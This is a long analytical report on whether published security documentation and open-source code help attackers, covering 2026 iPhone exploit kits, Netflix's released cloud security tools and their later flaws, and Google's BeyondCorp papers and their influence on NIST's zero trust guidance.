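The attacks that reached the most people in 2026 did not need to defeat MIE. In March, Google's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of ready-made iPhone exploits that had passed between several groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Coruna Exploit Kit Targets Older iPhones in Multi-Stage Campaigns* counted 23 vulnerabilities in five complete attack chains. Google's researchers first saw the kit in early 2025 with a customer of a commercial surveillance company. iVerify's opinion in *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) is that the kit came from the United States and that someone leaked or stole it before criminals used it to take cryptocurrency.

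A second kit, DarkSword, became public the same month. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* links it to suspected Russian state hackers and customers of a Turkish surveillance company. Between July 2025 and February 2026, Apple fixed, in stages, the six flaws that DarkSword exploits. In October, Mendes (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* that a new version was still infecting phones whose owners had not updated them.

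| Attack made public in 2026 | Devices and software | MIE present? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna, March | iPhones on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 | No | Spying and theft |
| DarkSword, March | iPhones on iOS 18.4 to 18.7 | No | Spying and theft |
| Calif's Mac exploit, May | M5 Macs on macOS 26.4.1 | Yes | Research |
| usbliter8, June | Devices with A12 and A13 chips | No | Research |
| Calif's jailbreak, October | iPhone 18 Pro on iOS 27.0.1; iPhone Duo on iOS 27.1 | Yes | Research |
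| Calif's Lockdown Mode attack, November | iPhone 18 Pro before iOS 27.2 | Yes | Research |

*La renaissance du jailbreak* (Bada, 2026) also reported the first public jailbreak of iOS 26, in August, but it worked only on a few older iPhones. Security Affairs' *Apple urges iPhone users to update* noted that Lockdown Mode blocked both exploit kits and that Apple had issued fixes for phones running versions as old as iOS 15. Installing updates would therefore have protected most victims. In November, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) described a security report in which criminals accounted for most detections of iPhone spyware once reserved for governments.

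Newer phones still faced real attacks. In September Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics software that Meta had reported. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) relays Apple's warning that someone had already used the flaw against specific targets.

### How much the documentation mattered

Attackers broke both documented and undocumented parts of the iPhone. None of these attacks can be traced to Apple's guide, because the details known to have been decisive either came from other sources or reached the attackers in ways that remain unexplained.

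| Part | What Apple had published | What the attacker had to know | Where they could have learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM (checkm8) | Its role in the boot chain | An error in its USB code | Apple's repair of the same error in iBoot |
| Triangulation registers | Nothing | Their location, function and check value | Unknown; perhaps a leak or reverse engineering |
| MIE | Its design and some limits | Flaws that survive it and a way to exploit them | Testing, with help from AI |

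The comparison is a weak test of whether publication matters, because the parts differ in much more than their documentation. The makers of commercial spyware are also the attackers least likely to need a guide, since their attack chains cost millions of dollars by Apple's estimate. Suppose a good description saves an engineer a month of reverse engineering, worth $20,000. That is 0.4 percent of the cost of a $5 million attack but 40 percent of a university team's $50,000 budget. Publication therefore probably helps independent researchers more than the best-funded attackers, if Apple also lets the researchers test what they read. AI may narrow this difference by making reverse engineering cheaper for everyone.

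Nobody can reliably compare the number of attacks on each kind of part either. Kaspersky, a security company, discovered Operation Triangulation because the attackers had infected its own employees' phones. Similar attacks on less watchful victims could have gone unnoticed, particularly if they used hardware that no outsider knew to examine.

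## Netflix's released security tools from 2014: adoption, flaws and abandonment

Starting in 2014, Netflix published the source code of tools that its own security staff used. Outsiders could read this code, whereas researchers had to take iPhones apart to check what Apple had written about them. Netflix runs its streaming service mainly on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and many of the tools manage or monitor AWS accounts.

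Describing a tool reveals much less than releasing its code. In a conference talk the same year, Kevin Glisson of Netflix's cloud security team described Monterey, an internal scanner that the company had not yet released. *Managing security for the cloud* (Edge, 2014) reports that Monterey looked for applications reachable from the internet and tested them for openings that should not be there. It tested them after they went live, because Netflix did not want security checks to slow its developers down. An attacker in the audience could infer that a flawed application might be online for a while before anyone noticed. Other companies could copy the idea, but they would have had to write the program themselves, and nobody outside Netflix could check its version for mistakes.

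Once a company releases its code, others can check it for errors and run it the same day. The code leaves out operational secrets, such as which accounts Netflix watches and what rules it has added for itself. A firm that installs the program, rather than building its own from a published design, takes on Netflix's mistakes as well as its own and depends on someone to fix them.

### What Netflix released

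Netflix built the first of these tools, Security Monkey, in 2011 because AWS then offered only limited ways to track changes, according to Computer Weekly's *Netflix releases its AWS monitoring tool Security Monkey into the wild*. By 2015 it monitored dozens of accounts, according to a Netflix talk listed in InfoconDB's *Going Bananas for Cloud Security* (2015). Netflix next released security meta search tools, which iTnews covered in *Netflix open sources security meta search tools*. SecureWorld (2017) listed most of the other tools released up to that year.

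| Tool | Released | Function | What it revealed about Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Monkey | June 2014 | Records changes to cloud settings and warns of unsafe ones | Staff checked settings after a change, not before |
| Scumblr and Sketchy | August 2014 | Search websites for threats and take screenshots of them | Staff watched public sites for talk of attacks |
| FIDO | 2015 | Automates the response to security incidents | Software did part of the work of responding |
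| Lemur | 2015 | Lets developers request the certificates that secure web connections | One system handled certificates and their private keys |
| BLESS | 2016 | Issues short-lived login certificates for servers | Servers accepted whatever BLESS had signed |
| Stethoscope | 2017 | Collects data on employees' devices and suggests improvements | Netflix relied partly on advice to its employees |
| Repokid and Aardvark | 2017 | Remove unused cloud permissions | Applications could start with more access than they needed |
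| Dispatch | By 2020 | Helps staff manage incidents | Staff kept incident records in one application |
| ConsoleMe | By 2021 | Manages permissions and access across AWS accounts | One system could grant access to many accounts |

The last column would help an attacker choose a target. Anyone who controlled Lemur, BLESS or ConsoleMe could reach much of the company, though an intruder already inside the network would probably find them without the published code.

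### How BLESS issues login certificates

Engineers usually log in to remote servers with a protocol called SSH. Each engineer has a private key, and each server keeps a list of the public keys it will accept. If an engineer with access to 500 servers loses her laptop, someone has to delete her public key from 500 lists, and a thief can still get into any server that person misses.

BLESS makes those lists unnecessary. It receives the engineer's public key and signs a certificate stating who may log in and for how long. The servers accept any current certificate with that signature. If certificates last five minutes, for example, a thief who copies one along with the engineer's private key has five minutes to open a connection, and nobody has to edit the 500 servers to shut the thief out.

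Anyone who stole the signing key could make a valid certificate for every server, so the key is now a far more valuable target than any laptop. Netflix therefore recommends giving *BLESS* its own AWS account, where it runs as a Lambda function that AWS starts only when a request arrives. The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the key is secret.

### How Repokid removes unused permissions

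AWS has thousands of permissions, such as permission to read files in a particular folder. In the magazine ;login: (2018), Netflix's Travis McPeak said that even experts may struggle to work out which ones an application needs.

The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how Netflix removed excess permissions after granting them. A new application gets a base set of permissions. Aardvark supplies AWS's data on which services the application has used, and Repokid removes permissions for the others. If Repokid detects a failure, it restores them. A forgotten application gradually loses all its permissions, so it is of little use to an intruder.

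According to Netflix's *Repokid*, the tool looks for unused services, so it can leave unnecessary permissions for services an application does use. Suppose an application has 200 permissions, 20 for each of ten AWS services, and uses only 12 of them, all in three services. The tool deletes the 140 permissions for the seven unused services and leaves 60, of which 48 are unnecessary.

| | Permissions left | Reduction |
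|---|---|---|
| Before Repokid | 200 | |
| After Repokid removes unused services | 60 | 70% |
| If someone removed every unused permission | 12 | 94% |

An intruder who takes over the application now has 60 permissions to abuse instead of 200. But the percentages can mislead, because some permissions matter far more than others. If one of the 48 lets the application delete a customer database, the intruder can still do the most serious damage.

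The method also relies on past use to predict future need. A program that prepares an annual tax report may look idle for eleven months, lose its permissions and fail in the twelfth. Restoring the permissions is easy, but the report may be late.

A reader of the code could work out that a permission survives if something keeps using it, so an intruder might use stolen permissions regularly to keep them. Each use would leave traces that Netflix could notice. Netflix had in any case described the method at conferences. McPeak's slides, *Netflix's layered approach to reducing risk of credential compromise*, state that Netflix continuously removes unused permissions and list other defenses, including one against using a server's credentials elsewhere.

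### Users and successors

Few companies have described their use of the tools in detail. Teads, an advertising company, explained in *Flexible and Secure SSH access to cloud infrastructure* that it chose BLESS to grant access service by service, set time limits on it and keep a record for auditors. Datadog's *Lemur* is the monitoring company's own copy of Netflix's Lemur. Contentsquare copied Dispatch to develop a project called "houston", according to the software catalog Ecosyste.ms. These copies show that engineers at both companies worked with the code or planned to, but not that either company relied on it.

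The number of copies, or forks, on the code-sharing site GitHub is even weaker evidence, because anyone can make a fork by pressing a button. In July 2025 Ecosyste.ms counted 789 forks of Security Monkey, 592 of Dispatch, 319 of Lemur and 222 of BLESS. Security Monkey had the most even though Netflix had retired it years earlier.

The developer of at least one later tool, LKP, credits Netflix's BLESS with introducing the idea of issuing SSH certificates through AWS Lambda. LKP does the same but adds finer control over who may log in to which server. Certonid, by Mailtrap's Alexey Vasiliev, works in much the same way. Vasiliev (2020) mentions in *Certonid* that he tried several tools before writing his own, so BLESS may have influenced him, but the resemblance alone does not prove it.

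The same caution applies to AWS. Its Access Analyzer can write a permission policy from a log of what an application has done, and ramimac.me's *Industrial IAM Service Role Creation* treats it and Repokid as alternatives. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warns that the log omits many actions, so the policy may lack permissions the application needs. AWS also sells Config, which tracks changes to cloud settings as Security Monkey did, and later added rules that check those settings against a customer's guidelines. Amazon could have taken these ideas from Netflix's code, heard them directly from Netflix, which Computer Weekly called its biggest customer, or thought of them independently.

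### Flaws in the tools

From 2022 to 2024, Netflix rated five flaws in its open-source software critical, four of them in ConsoleMe and Dispatch, according to its *Security Bulletins*. One of the ConsoleMe flaws let a user read server files that should have been off limits. CVELogic lists a milder flaw in Security Monkey versions before 0.8.0, whose logout function could send a user to any website. The table gives other examples, with Netflix's rating, a standard severity score out of 10, or both.

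| Tool | Flaw | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemur | Logged-in users could obtain private keys | Important | Version 0.9.0, March 2021 |
| Lemur | Default passwords were too predictable | Low; 7.5 | Version 1.3.2, February 2023 |
| Dispatch | An error message exposed the secret that signs login tokens | Critical; 7.5 | Release of August 17, 2023 |
| Dispatch | The server ran code that users put in message templates | Critical; 9.4 | Release of July 31, 2024 |
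| Lemur | Users could gain privileges through a flaw in directory logins | 8.1 | Version 1.9.0, April 2026 |
| Lemur | Read-only users could see passwords for other servers | 7.7 | Version 1.9.3, July 2026 |

Netflix called the predictable passwords a low risk, but Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Netflix > High* lists them at 7.5. A company that trusted Netflix's rating and installed only urgent fixes could reasonably have skipped this one.

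OSV's *CVE-2023-40171* advises users who might be affected by the 2023 Dispatch flaw to replace the secret as well as install the fix, because anyone who had already seen the secret could still forge tokens. Storm-0558 did much the same with Microsoft's key. Netflix credited a researcher called StrCXY for the 2024 Dispatch flaw. That flaw has the highest score in the table, even though an attacker needed a privileged account to use it.

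Most of Lemur's known flaws became public in 2026, eleven years after its release. Snyk's *LDAP Injection Affecting lemur package, versions [,1.9.0)* (2026) credits the directory flaw to someone called kuranikaran, who also found a second flaw in Lemur's connection to company directories. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lemur package* lists 14 more for 2026. In many of them, Lemur checked that a user had logged in but not that the user was allowed to do what they asked. An outsider would usually need an employee's account to exploit these flaws, but could then do far more than that employee was supposed to.

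Netflix had trouble fixing Lemur's flaws. Lemur's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 1.9.1, released in May, changed a default setting to close a gap that let even read-only users make changes. The new setting also stopped ordinary users at many companies from issuing certificates, so Netflix reversed it in June and blocked only the read-only users. Version 1.9.2 fixed five other flaws, but researchers soon got around two of those fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-71303* explains that, in one case, Lemur checked an address when a user first entered it but not when the user later edited it. Another of the five flaws was that Lemur stored passwords unencrypted after administrators reset them. Netflix had added such resets in October 2023, so that flaw was probably less than three years old, and outside readers could not have found it in Lemur's earlier code.

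Several of the advisories identify the file, and sometimes the exact lines, containing the flaw. They are traceable uses of what Netflix published, and they led to repairs. An attacker can also use them to locate the flaw in any copy of Lemur that its owner has not updated.

It is unclear whether anyone has followed those directions. RadicalNotion.AI's *Netflix lemur Vulnerabilities* counts 18 Lemur entries in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. Attack code or a demonstration is public for 12 of them, but none is on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-71307* (2026), notes only a proof of concept for the exposed server passwords, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-71307* (2026) found no report of real attacks by November 17. For the 2024 Dispatch flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-7093* (2024) lists exploitation as "none",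 but an official entered that the day after the flaw became public, too early to mean much. Companies also tend to run these tools on internal networks, where outside sensors would not detect an attack. Nobody has publicly traced an attack on Netflix itself to the released code.

### Retirement

Netflix announced on Security Monkey's page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that the tool would reach its end of life in 2020. It directed AWS customers to AWS Config and Google's customers to Cloud Asset Inventory. Security Monkey runs on Python 2.7, which Python's developers also stopped supporting in 2020.

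Lemur ended more abruptly. Netflix released version 1.9.3, with its security fixes, on July 6, 2026. By the next day it had marked the project as a public archive, so people could read and copy the code but not submit changes. The official record of the exposed server passwords appeared six weeks later. In November the download page, Netflix's *Lemur* (2026), still offered version 1.9.3 under a badge marking the project "active".

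| Tool | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Security Monkey | Archived; last code change in February 2021 |
| Repokid | No code changes in the two years to mid-2025 |
| BLESS | Last known code change in August 2024 |
| Dispatch | Netflix was still updating it in August 2025 |
| ConsoleMe | Archived by March 2026 |
| Lemur | Archived by July 7, 2026, a day after its last release |

An archived program keeps running, so nothing forces a company to replace it. If a researcher finds another flaw in Lemur, Netflix is unlikely to fix it, and attackers can search the same code for flaws. These tools are more dangerous than most old software because of the access they need. Lemur handles private keys, BLESS holds a key that every server trusts, and Repokid can rewrite permissions. A company that stops using BLESS must also configure its servers to stop trusting that key, or someone with an old copy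 of it could still get in.

Security Monkey has no built-in checks for services that AWS has introduced since 2021. Staff who see no warnings may conclude that their settings for those services are safe when the tool has not checked them.

Many companies do not know that they depend on abandoned code. IT Brew's *An ‘EmeritOSS’ effort maintains archived open-source projects* (2026) cites an estimate by the software security company Sonatype that 5 to 15 percent of the components in large organizations' software no longer receive fixes. EmeritOSS had taken over maintenance of 13 archived projects by January 2026. A company can also repair its own copy, as Datadog could with Lemur, but it then has to find and fix the flaws that Netflix once handled.

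## Google's BeyondCorp papers from 2014 and their path into government standards

In January 2010 Google disclosed that intruders from China had broken into its corporate systems in 2009 and stolen intellectual property. The attack, known as Operation Aurora, prompted Google to redesign how employees and their devices reach internal applications, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page on a website whose blog came from ScaleFT, a seller of access software. Ward and Beyer (2014) did not mention Aurora in *BeyondCorp*, the first paper on the new design. They wrote only that Google's experience had shown that trust in internal networks was misplaced.

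"BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security" compares an ordinary company network to a medieval castle with thick walls and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets in can use whatever is inside. Suppose a company has 300 internal applications and an accountant needs 15 of them. If malware infects her office computer, it can try to connect to all 300, because the network treats any computer inside the building as trusted. Security engineers call this spread between machines lateral movement. If the company instead checks every request against what that person and that computer need, the malware can reach at most 15 applications, though payroll may still be among them.

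BeyondCorp is Google's version of that check. Google described it in seven articles in the magazine ;login: between 2014 and 2023, and in blog posts such as Harl (2019), which covers deciding which devices to trust. Unlike Netflix, Google did not release its code, so others could copy the design but had to build or buy the software.

### How the system decides

BeyondCorp depends on an inventory of the devices that Google has bought and manages, because only those devices can reach the company's internal applications. Each computer in the inventory holds a certificate, a digital identity card with a matching private key. The certificate identifies the device's record in the inventory but does not grant access by itself.

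*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explained how Google keeps those records up to date. More than 15 systems send the inventory about three million changes a day, including patch levels and the results of security scans. Working out which reports concern the same machine is difficult. Purchasing staff may have recorded a laptop's serial number, while the encryption system records only the serial number of its hard drive and the network records only the address of its network card. A technician who moves a drive from one laptop to another can corrupt both records.

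A program called the Trust Inferer reads each record and assigns the device a trust tier. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and records that agree with one another. A laptop that lacks a minor patch can drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications. If it lacks a critical patch, it may reach only the services that can repair it, and a stolen laptop can reach nothing. Google can change a tier before the device requests access, as it did for devices that might have had Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android.

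The Access Control Engine then judges each request. In Ward and Beyer's main example, it allows a request only if

u ∈ G, d ∈ M, T(u) ≥ a and T(d) ≥ b

Here u is the user, G is the group entitled to use the application, d is the device, and M is the set of managed devices in good standing. T is Google's current level of trust in the user or the device, and a and b are the lowest levels the application accepts.

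Requests pass through the access proxy, a gateway on the public internet that applies the engine's decision. An employee's requests therefore take the same route from a coffee shop as from her desk. She does not need a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that would put her laptop inside the company's network. In the office, her laptop joins an "unprivileged" network that offers little more than an internet connection.

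With BeyondCorp, Google stopped trusting computers simply because they were inside its buildings. It kept strict rules about what could pass between the employees' network and the rest of its systems, so press coverage such as Silicon Republic's *Google warns of the death of the firewall* overstated the change.

### One request from two laptops

Ward and Beyer traced a request to codereview.corp.google.com, where engineers review one another's code. An engineer opens the site on her managed laptop, which presents its certificate to the access proxy. The proxy cannot yet identify her, so it sends her to a sign-on page, where she enters her password and a second factor, such as a code from another device. The sign-on system gives her a short-lived token and sends her back to the proxy. The proxy can now identify both the laptop and its user, and the engine applies its four tests to this request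 and each one that follows.

If the engineer passes, the proxy removes her credentials and forwards the request over an encrypted channel on which the proxy and the application have each proved their identity. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that removing the credentials prevents the application from reusing them to pose as her and lets it run its own login without confusion. The proxy leaves some decisions to the application, such as whether she may change a particular file.

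Now suppose a thief has her password and tries the same site from a laptop of his own.

| Check | Engineer on her managed laptop | Thief on an unknown laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Valid and in the inventory | None |
| Password | Correct | Correct |
| Second factor | Correct | Missing, unless he tricks her into giving it |
| Member of an engineering group | Yes | Yes, if he gets a token in her name |
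| Trust in the user | High | Perhaps lower, because of the new location |
| Managed device in good standing | Yes | No |
| Trust in the device | High | None |
| Result | The application receives the request | The proxy refuses it |

The password alone does not get him past the sign-on page. If he also obtains the second factor, he still fails because of his laptop. Copying her certificate might not help either. He cannot copy the private key if her laptop keeps it in a security chip. If he moves the certificate to another machine, the inventory can detect it on two devices with different serial numbers and lower the trust assigned to both.

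An attacker would do much better to take over the employee's own laptop while she is logged in, because all the checks could then succeed. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) recognized this in *BeyondCorp*, writing that "the platforms that make up the fleet are the new perimeter." They listed ten kinds of threat to the devices, including malware and attackers who hide their tracks, and matched each with a type of defense. BeyondCorp thus makes a stolen password much less useful, but it depends more on the security of each laptop.

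### What the papers told potential attackers

The papers gave many details as well as principles. The table lists some that an attacker might have wanted, most of them from the 2016 paper on the access proxy.

| What Google published | What an attacker could infer | What limited its value |
|---|---|---|
| The names of an internal application and of the proxy | Where to send requests | Anyone could look up both names |
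| The engine obeys the first rule that matches | A badly placed rule can cancel those below it | Google did not publish its full list of rules |
| Phones use an identifier from the operating system or management software, not a certificate | Phones may be easier to imitate than laptops | Google revealed little about how it checks the identifier |
| Google ignores certificate revocation | A stolen certificate works until the inventory changes | Changes usually reach the gateways in under a second |
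| A stolen certificate authority key is not enough | The inventory is a better target | The attacker must still break into the inventory |
| Some office traffic passed the proxy without a certificate | Certain old applications had weaker checks | The device needed a certificate to join the office network |

The order of the rules matters because the engine stops at the first one that applies. Suppose rule 1 refuses everyone whose access Google has revoked, and rule 2 admits a group of outside vendors to one application. Rule 1 blocks a vendor whom Google has dismissed but not yet removed from the group. If rule 2 came first, it would admit him. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledged that one rule can keep another from taking effect, but found that their security team could reason about the system fairly easily. An attacker who knew about this problem would still have to find a mistake in their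 order without seeing the rules.

Companies normally publish a list of canceled certificates that their servers must check. Google instead changes the device's record in its inventory. If an employee reports a stolen laptop, the company lowers the laptop's tier, and its certificate no longer gives access to anything. Cittadini and colleagues named delay as the main weakness of this method, since some data sources take several minutes to report a change. That delay matters less than an unnoticed theft, which gives an attacker far more time and which a revocation list would not address either.

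The same reasoning applies to the certificate authority key, which Google uses to sign the certificates. Someone who stole it could produce a valid certificate for any laptop, but the engine would not trust a laptop that had no record in the inventory. Storm-0558 faced no such check when it used its stolen Microsoft key. Google's safeguard does not depend on secrecy, and describing it probably helped defenders more than attackers.

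Cittadini and colleagues also described an emergency in which someone had found a flaw in plug-ins that came with Google's Chrome browser, before a fix was widely installed. Google wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated Chrome to a page of update instructions, and it applied the rule across the whole company within 30 minutes. This account showed attackers how quickly Google could react once it knew of a flaw, and it gave other companies a good reason to route all their requests through one gateway.

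Most of these details point an attacker toward the inventory. Osborn and colleagues added that a very small group of maintainers could use a log to restore an earlier version of the inventory after a disaster. Those maintainers would be attractive targets, though the paper did not identify them. Outsiders can send requests to the proxy but cannot examine the inventory behind it, so honest researchers can confirm very little of what Google wrote.

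### What Google kept to itself

Google was less open about its access rules than about the mechanism that enforced them. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reported that the proxy refused about 12 million web requests a day. Employees wanted to know why their requests were refused, but a full explanation would also help a thief, because it might name the group he needed to join or the patch his laptop lacked.

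Google therefore put the explanations on a separate site with stricter access rules than the public error page. The site shows trusted employees the exact reason and less trusted ones a vaguer one. In extreme cases, it shows only an instruction to contact the help desk, whose staff check the person's identity first. Google treats its access rules as secret, although anyone can read how the engine applies them.

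The series also leaves out the exact requirements for each tier and the names of the applications with exemptions. Those omissions are reasonable, but the lack of results is a bigger problem for readers who want to know whether the design works. Osborn and colleagues believed that it had substantially improved Google's security, and they reported that a larger share of devices had the latest patches, but no paper in the series counts intrusions before and after the change. In *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) gave what they called a rough estimate that the gains in productivity easily outweighed the costs.

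The papers also cover only part of Google's defenses. They explain how employees reach corporate applications but contain little about how Google protects customers' data on the servers that run its public services.

### The cases that did not fit

Ward and Beyer wrote in 2014 that the proxy handled all of Google's enterprise applications, but later in the same paper they admitted that a "long tail" of work would take time to move. Only the later papers reported how long it took.

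Peck and colleagues reported that Google took years to require certificates throughout its office network, and several more to let trust tiers decide which network a device joined. To avoid interrupting people's work, Google installed a program on their computers that recorded which connections the new network would block. According to Ward and Beyer, Google looked for devices on which more than 99.9 percent of traffic would get through for 30 days, and began blocking the rest of the traffic on those above 99.99 percent. This process also revealed services that Google thought it had shut down. Once most web applications were behind the proxy, Google moved over half its devices to the new network within a year.

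The remainder was much harder. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) described programs that could not present a certificate, needed direct connections that the proxy did not handle, or identified users by their network address. Some supported financial operations and building security. Employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problems. Google also left openings in the new network for printers, SSH logins and an emergency chat system.

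Many of these exceptions lasted far longer than Google had planned. After the first successes, managers lost interest in the project and underfunded the rest of it. Google also shut down the analysis that had been finding the difficult cases. The number of people on the old network then grew, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what those users needed. Gonçalves and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that the last 20 percent of the migration took disproportionate effort.

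When the pandemic closed its offices, Google moved many of the remaining users to its VPN, which BeyondCorp was supposed to replace. Gonçalves and colleagues defended the move as a compromise, because a VPN at least let Google control which traffic each group could send. By June 2023 the company had closed the openings for printers, SSH and chat, but some employees still relied on the VPN.

Gonçalves and colleagues sensibly described the openings only after Google had closed them. Attackers could no longer use the printer opening, but other companies could learn that a temporary exception needs an owner and an expiry date. Peck and colleagues had taken more of a risk in 2017, when they mentioned temporary openings for "critical services" without making clear whether all of them had ended, though they did not name the services.

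### Ideas older than BeyondCorp

Zero trust is a design in which being on the company network gives no access, and each request is judged by user, device and policy. Google did not invent this principle. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the subject, traces it to three earlier sources and does not include Google in that history.

In 2004, the Jericho Forum publicized "de-perimeterization", the argument that companies should stop relying on a single wall around a large network. The US Defense Department's "black core" was a plan to protect individual transactions instead of the edge of the network. Kolide's *The History, Evolution, and Controversies of Zero Trust* dates the proposal to 2005, while Zscaler's *Why tell the story of zero trust?* dates the published model to 2007 and adds that it struggled to gain support. John Kindervag, an analyst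 at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" in 2010.

Google had begun its redesign by then, so Kindervag's term cannot have been the starting point. The BeyondCorp papers added a large company's account of carrying out such a redesign, including details such as mismatched serial numbers and problems with printers. The Jericho Forum could argue that companies should stop relying on a network perimeter, but it could not point to a company of Google's size that had described how it did so.

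### From the papers to NIST's standard

The best evidence of the BeyondCorp papers' influence comes from Scott Rose, the lead author of the NIST guide. In Pomerium's *Q&A with Zero Trust Architecture Writers from NIST* (2022), he recalled that the Federal CIO Council, a group of technology officers from US agencies, met to discuss them. Its members held workshops and then approached NIST, which writes security guidance for civilian agencies.

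Rose was speaking several years later, to a company that sells this type of access software, but he was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to flatter Google. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, confirms that its researchers worked with the Council from late 2018 and that the guide resulted from that work, but it does not establish what the Council had been reading.

Rose also gave a reason unrelated to Google. Agencies such as the Department of the Interior had staff in scattered parks and forests and did not want to build a trusted network at every site. Officials therefore seem to have found in the papers a possible answer to a problem they already had. On that evidence, this use of the papers is traceable, and it is probably the most important use of any BeyondCorp paper.

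NIST published the guide, Special Publication 800-207, in August 2020. Its definition of zero trust centers on making accurate decisions about each request and granting the least access necessary, on a network assumed to be compromised already. Rose and colleagues explained the aim by comparing a network to an airport. Once passengers pass the security checkpoint, they are all trusted equally in the boarding area. A zero trust design shrinks that area as far as possible, ideally to a single application, by moving the checkpoint closer to it.

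The main components of the guide's architecture resemble Google's. A "policy engine" decides whether to grant access, as the Access Control Engine does, and requests pass through a "policy enforcement point", as they do through Google's access proxy. In both, other systems supply information about users and devices. But NIST took some of its vocabulary from an existing access-control standard, XACML, so the resemblance does not prove that it copied Google. The guide also allows more varied designs. For example, Google admits only devices it manages, whereas an agency following the guide may let employees use their own.

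Rose and colleagues advised agencies to protect network diagrams, configuration files and similar "architecture documents", because intruders could use them to choose targets. They gave the same warning about the tool that holds the access rules, because an attacker could use it to find out whose account is worth stealing. The officials who requested the guide had been reading Google's account of its own architecture. Publishing such an account can be reconciled with the advice if the documents to be protected are those that contain current details. Google published how its proxy works but withheld the lists of who may use what.

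### From guidance to a federal requirement

In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 directed federal agencies toward zero trust. The Office of Management and Budget followed in 2022 with memorandum M-22-09, the federal zero trust strategy. According to Rolling Thunder Security, the memorandum required agencies to move toward zero trust by September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year.

Agencies had to start adopting zero trust even though Rose and colleagues had surveyed the products on sale in 2020 and concluded that they were not yet mature enough for widespread use. No vendor supplied everything an agency would need, and the products often communicated through proprietary interfaces.

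In June 2025, more than eight months after the deadline, NIST released the final version of Special Publication 1800-35, a practical guide. According to NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), the guide contains 19 example systems that researchers at NIST's cybersecurity center and 24 vendors built from commercial products. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2025) presented the examples as consistent with the principles of the 2020 guide.

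The examples suggest that the products had matured, because a buyer in 2025 could assemble a working system without writing one from scratch as Google had. They are weaker evidence about security, because laboratory tests can show that a design blocks the requests it should, but not how well it works when thousands of employees ask for exceptions. The vendors, whose staff are listed in the guide as contributors, also had an interest in the outcome.

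### Adoption and effect

For years it was unclear whether the model would work outside Google. In January 2018, *BeyondCorp Weekly 48* (Dwyer, 2018) described a lively online debate about it. Dwyer, who worked for ScaleFT, saw growing evidence that companies of all kinds were trying to adopt the model. Google had unusual advantages. Peck and colleagues noted that it preferred applications that run in a browser, which are the easiest to put behind a proxy. A factory or hospital with twenty-year-old software would begin with far more of the cases that Google left until last.

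Surveys suggest that interest grew quickly. *The history, evolution, and controversies of zero trust* (Atwell, 2024) cites an Okta survey in which 61 percent of organizations had a defined zero trust initiative in 2023, up from 16 percent in 2018. Okta sells identity management software, so it benefits if zero trust looks popular. An "initiative" may also be only a plan and a budget. By that measure, Google would have counted as an adopter in 2010, though it was still moving people off its VPN in 2023.

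The survey also cannot show how many of these organizations were following Google. They could just as well have started from Kindervag's work, NIST's guide or a sales presentation. ADMIN Magazine's *Zero Trust as a security strategy* does credit Google's approach with inspiring other technology companies, and gives Netflix as an example.

There is even less public evidence on whether zero trust prevents breaches. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not yet developed ways to measure its success against older designs. They also expected attackers to adapt, either by tricking people into giving up second factors or by concentrating on systems that still relied on the old perimeter. Two years later, Rose told Pomerium that auditors were struggling with how to show that the new designs were better. Zero trust systems are supposed to keep changing their rules, but a federal approval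 describes a system as it is on one day.

Breach rates would be difficult to compare, even with care. Suppose 1,000 adopters suffer 20 serious breaches in a year and 1,000 other firms suffer 40. The adopters may also have more security staff and newer computers, which could explain the whole difference. They may also detect more of their breaches, because a central proxy logs every request, which would make their record look worse. A good study would have to follow similar organizations before and after the change, and measure how far intruders got as well as how often they got in. As of 2026, neither the NIST guides nor the surveys contain such a comparison.

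The argument for the design is still sound in principle, because a stolen password opens fewer applications if an intruder has to pass a fresh check at each one. The practical benefit depends on how many applications a firm has put behind the checks, and firms seldom publish that number.

### A term that sells products

By 2018 new security companies were selling systems like Google's, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018). In 2019 the research firm Gartner named the product category "zero trust network access", according to TechTarget's *The history and evolution of zero-trust security*. Many firms could now buy the kind of system Google had spent years building, though some products sold under the label did much less.

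Atwell reports a backlash among security professionals, who think vendors have diluted the term "zero trust" until it is no longer useful. She adds that companies boast of their zero trust programs while privately making exceptions. Her article appeared on the blog of 1Password, a security vendor, but Oliver Borchert, Rose's co-author at NIST, has less of a commercial stake and supports the complaint. He told Pomerium that some vendors might exaggerate how fully their products meet the definition, while others had suitable products and did not use the term.

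A buyer can test such claims by asking whether the product would stop the thief in the earlier example. A product that checks his password and second factor but not his laptop would let him in. It might still be useful, but it would lack BeyondCorp's device check, which stopped him.

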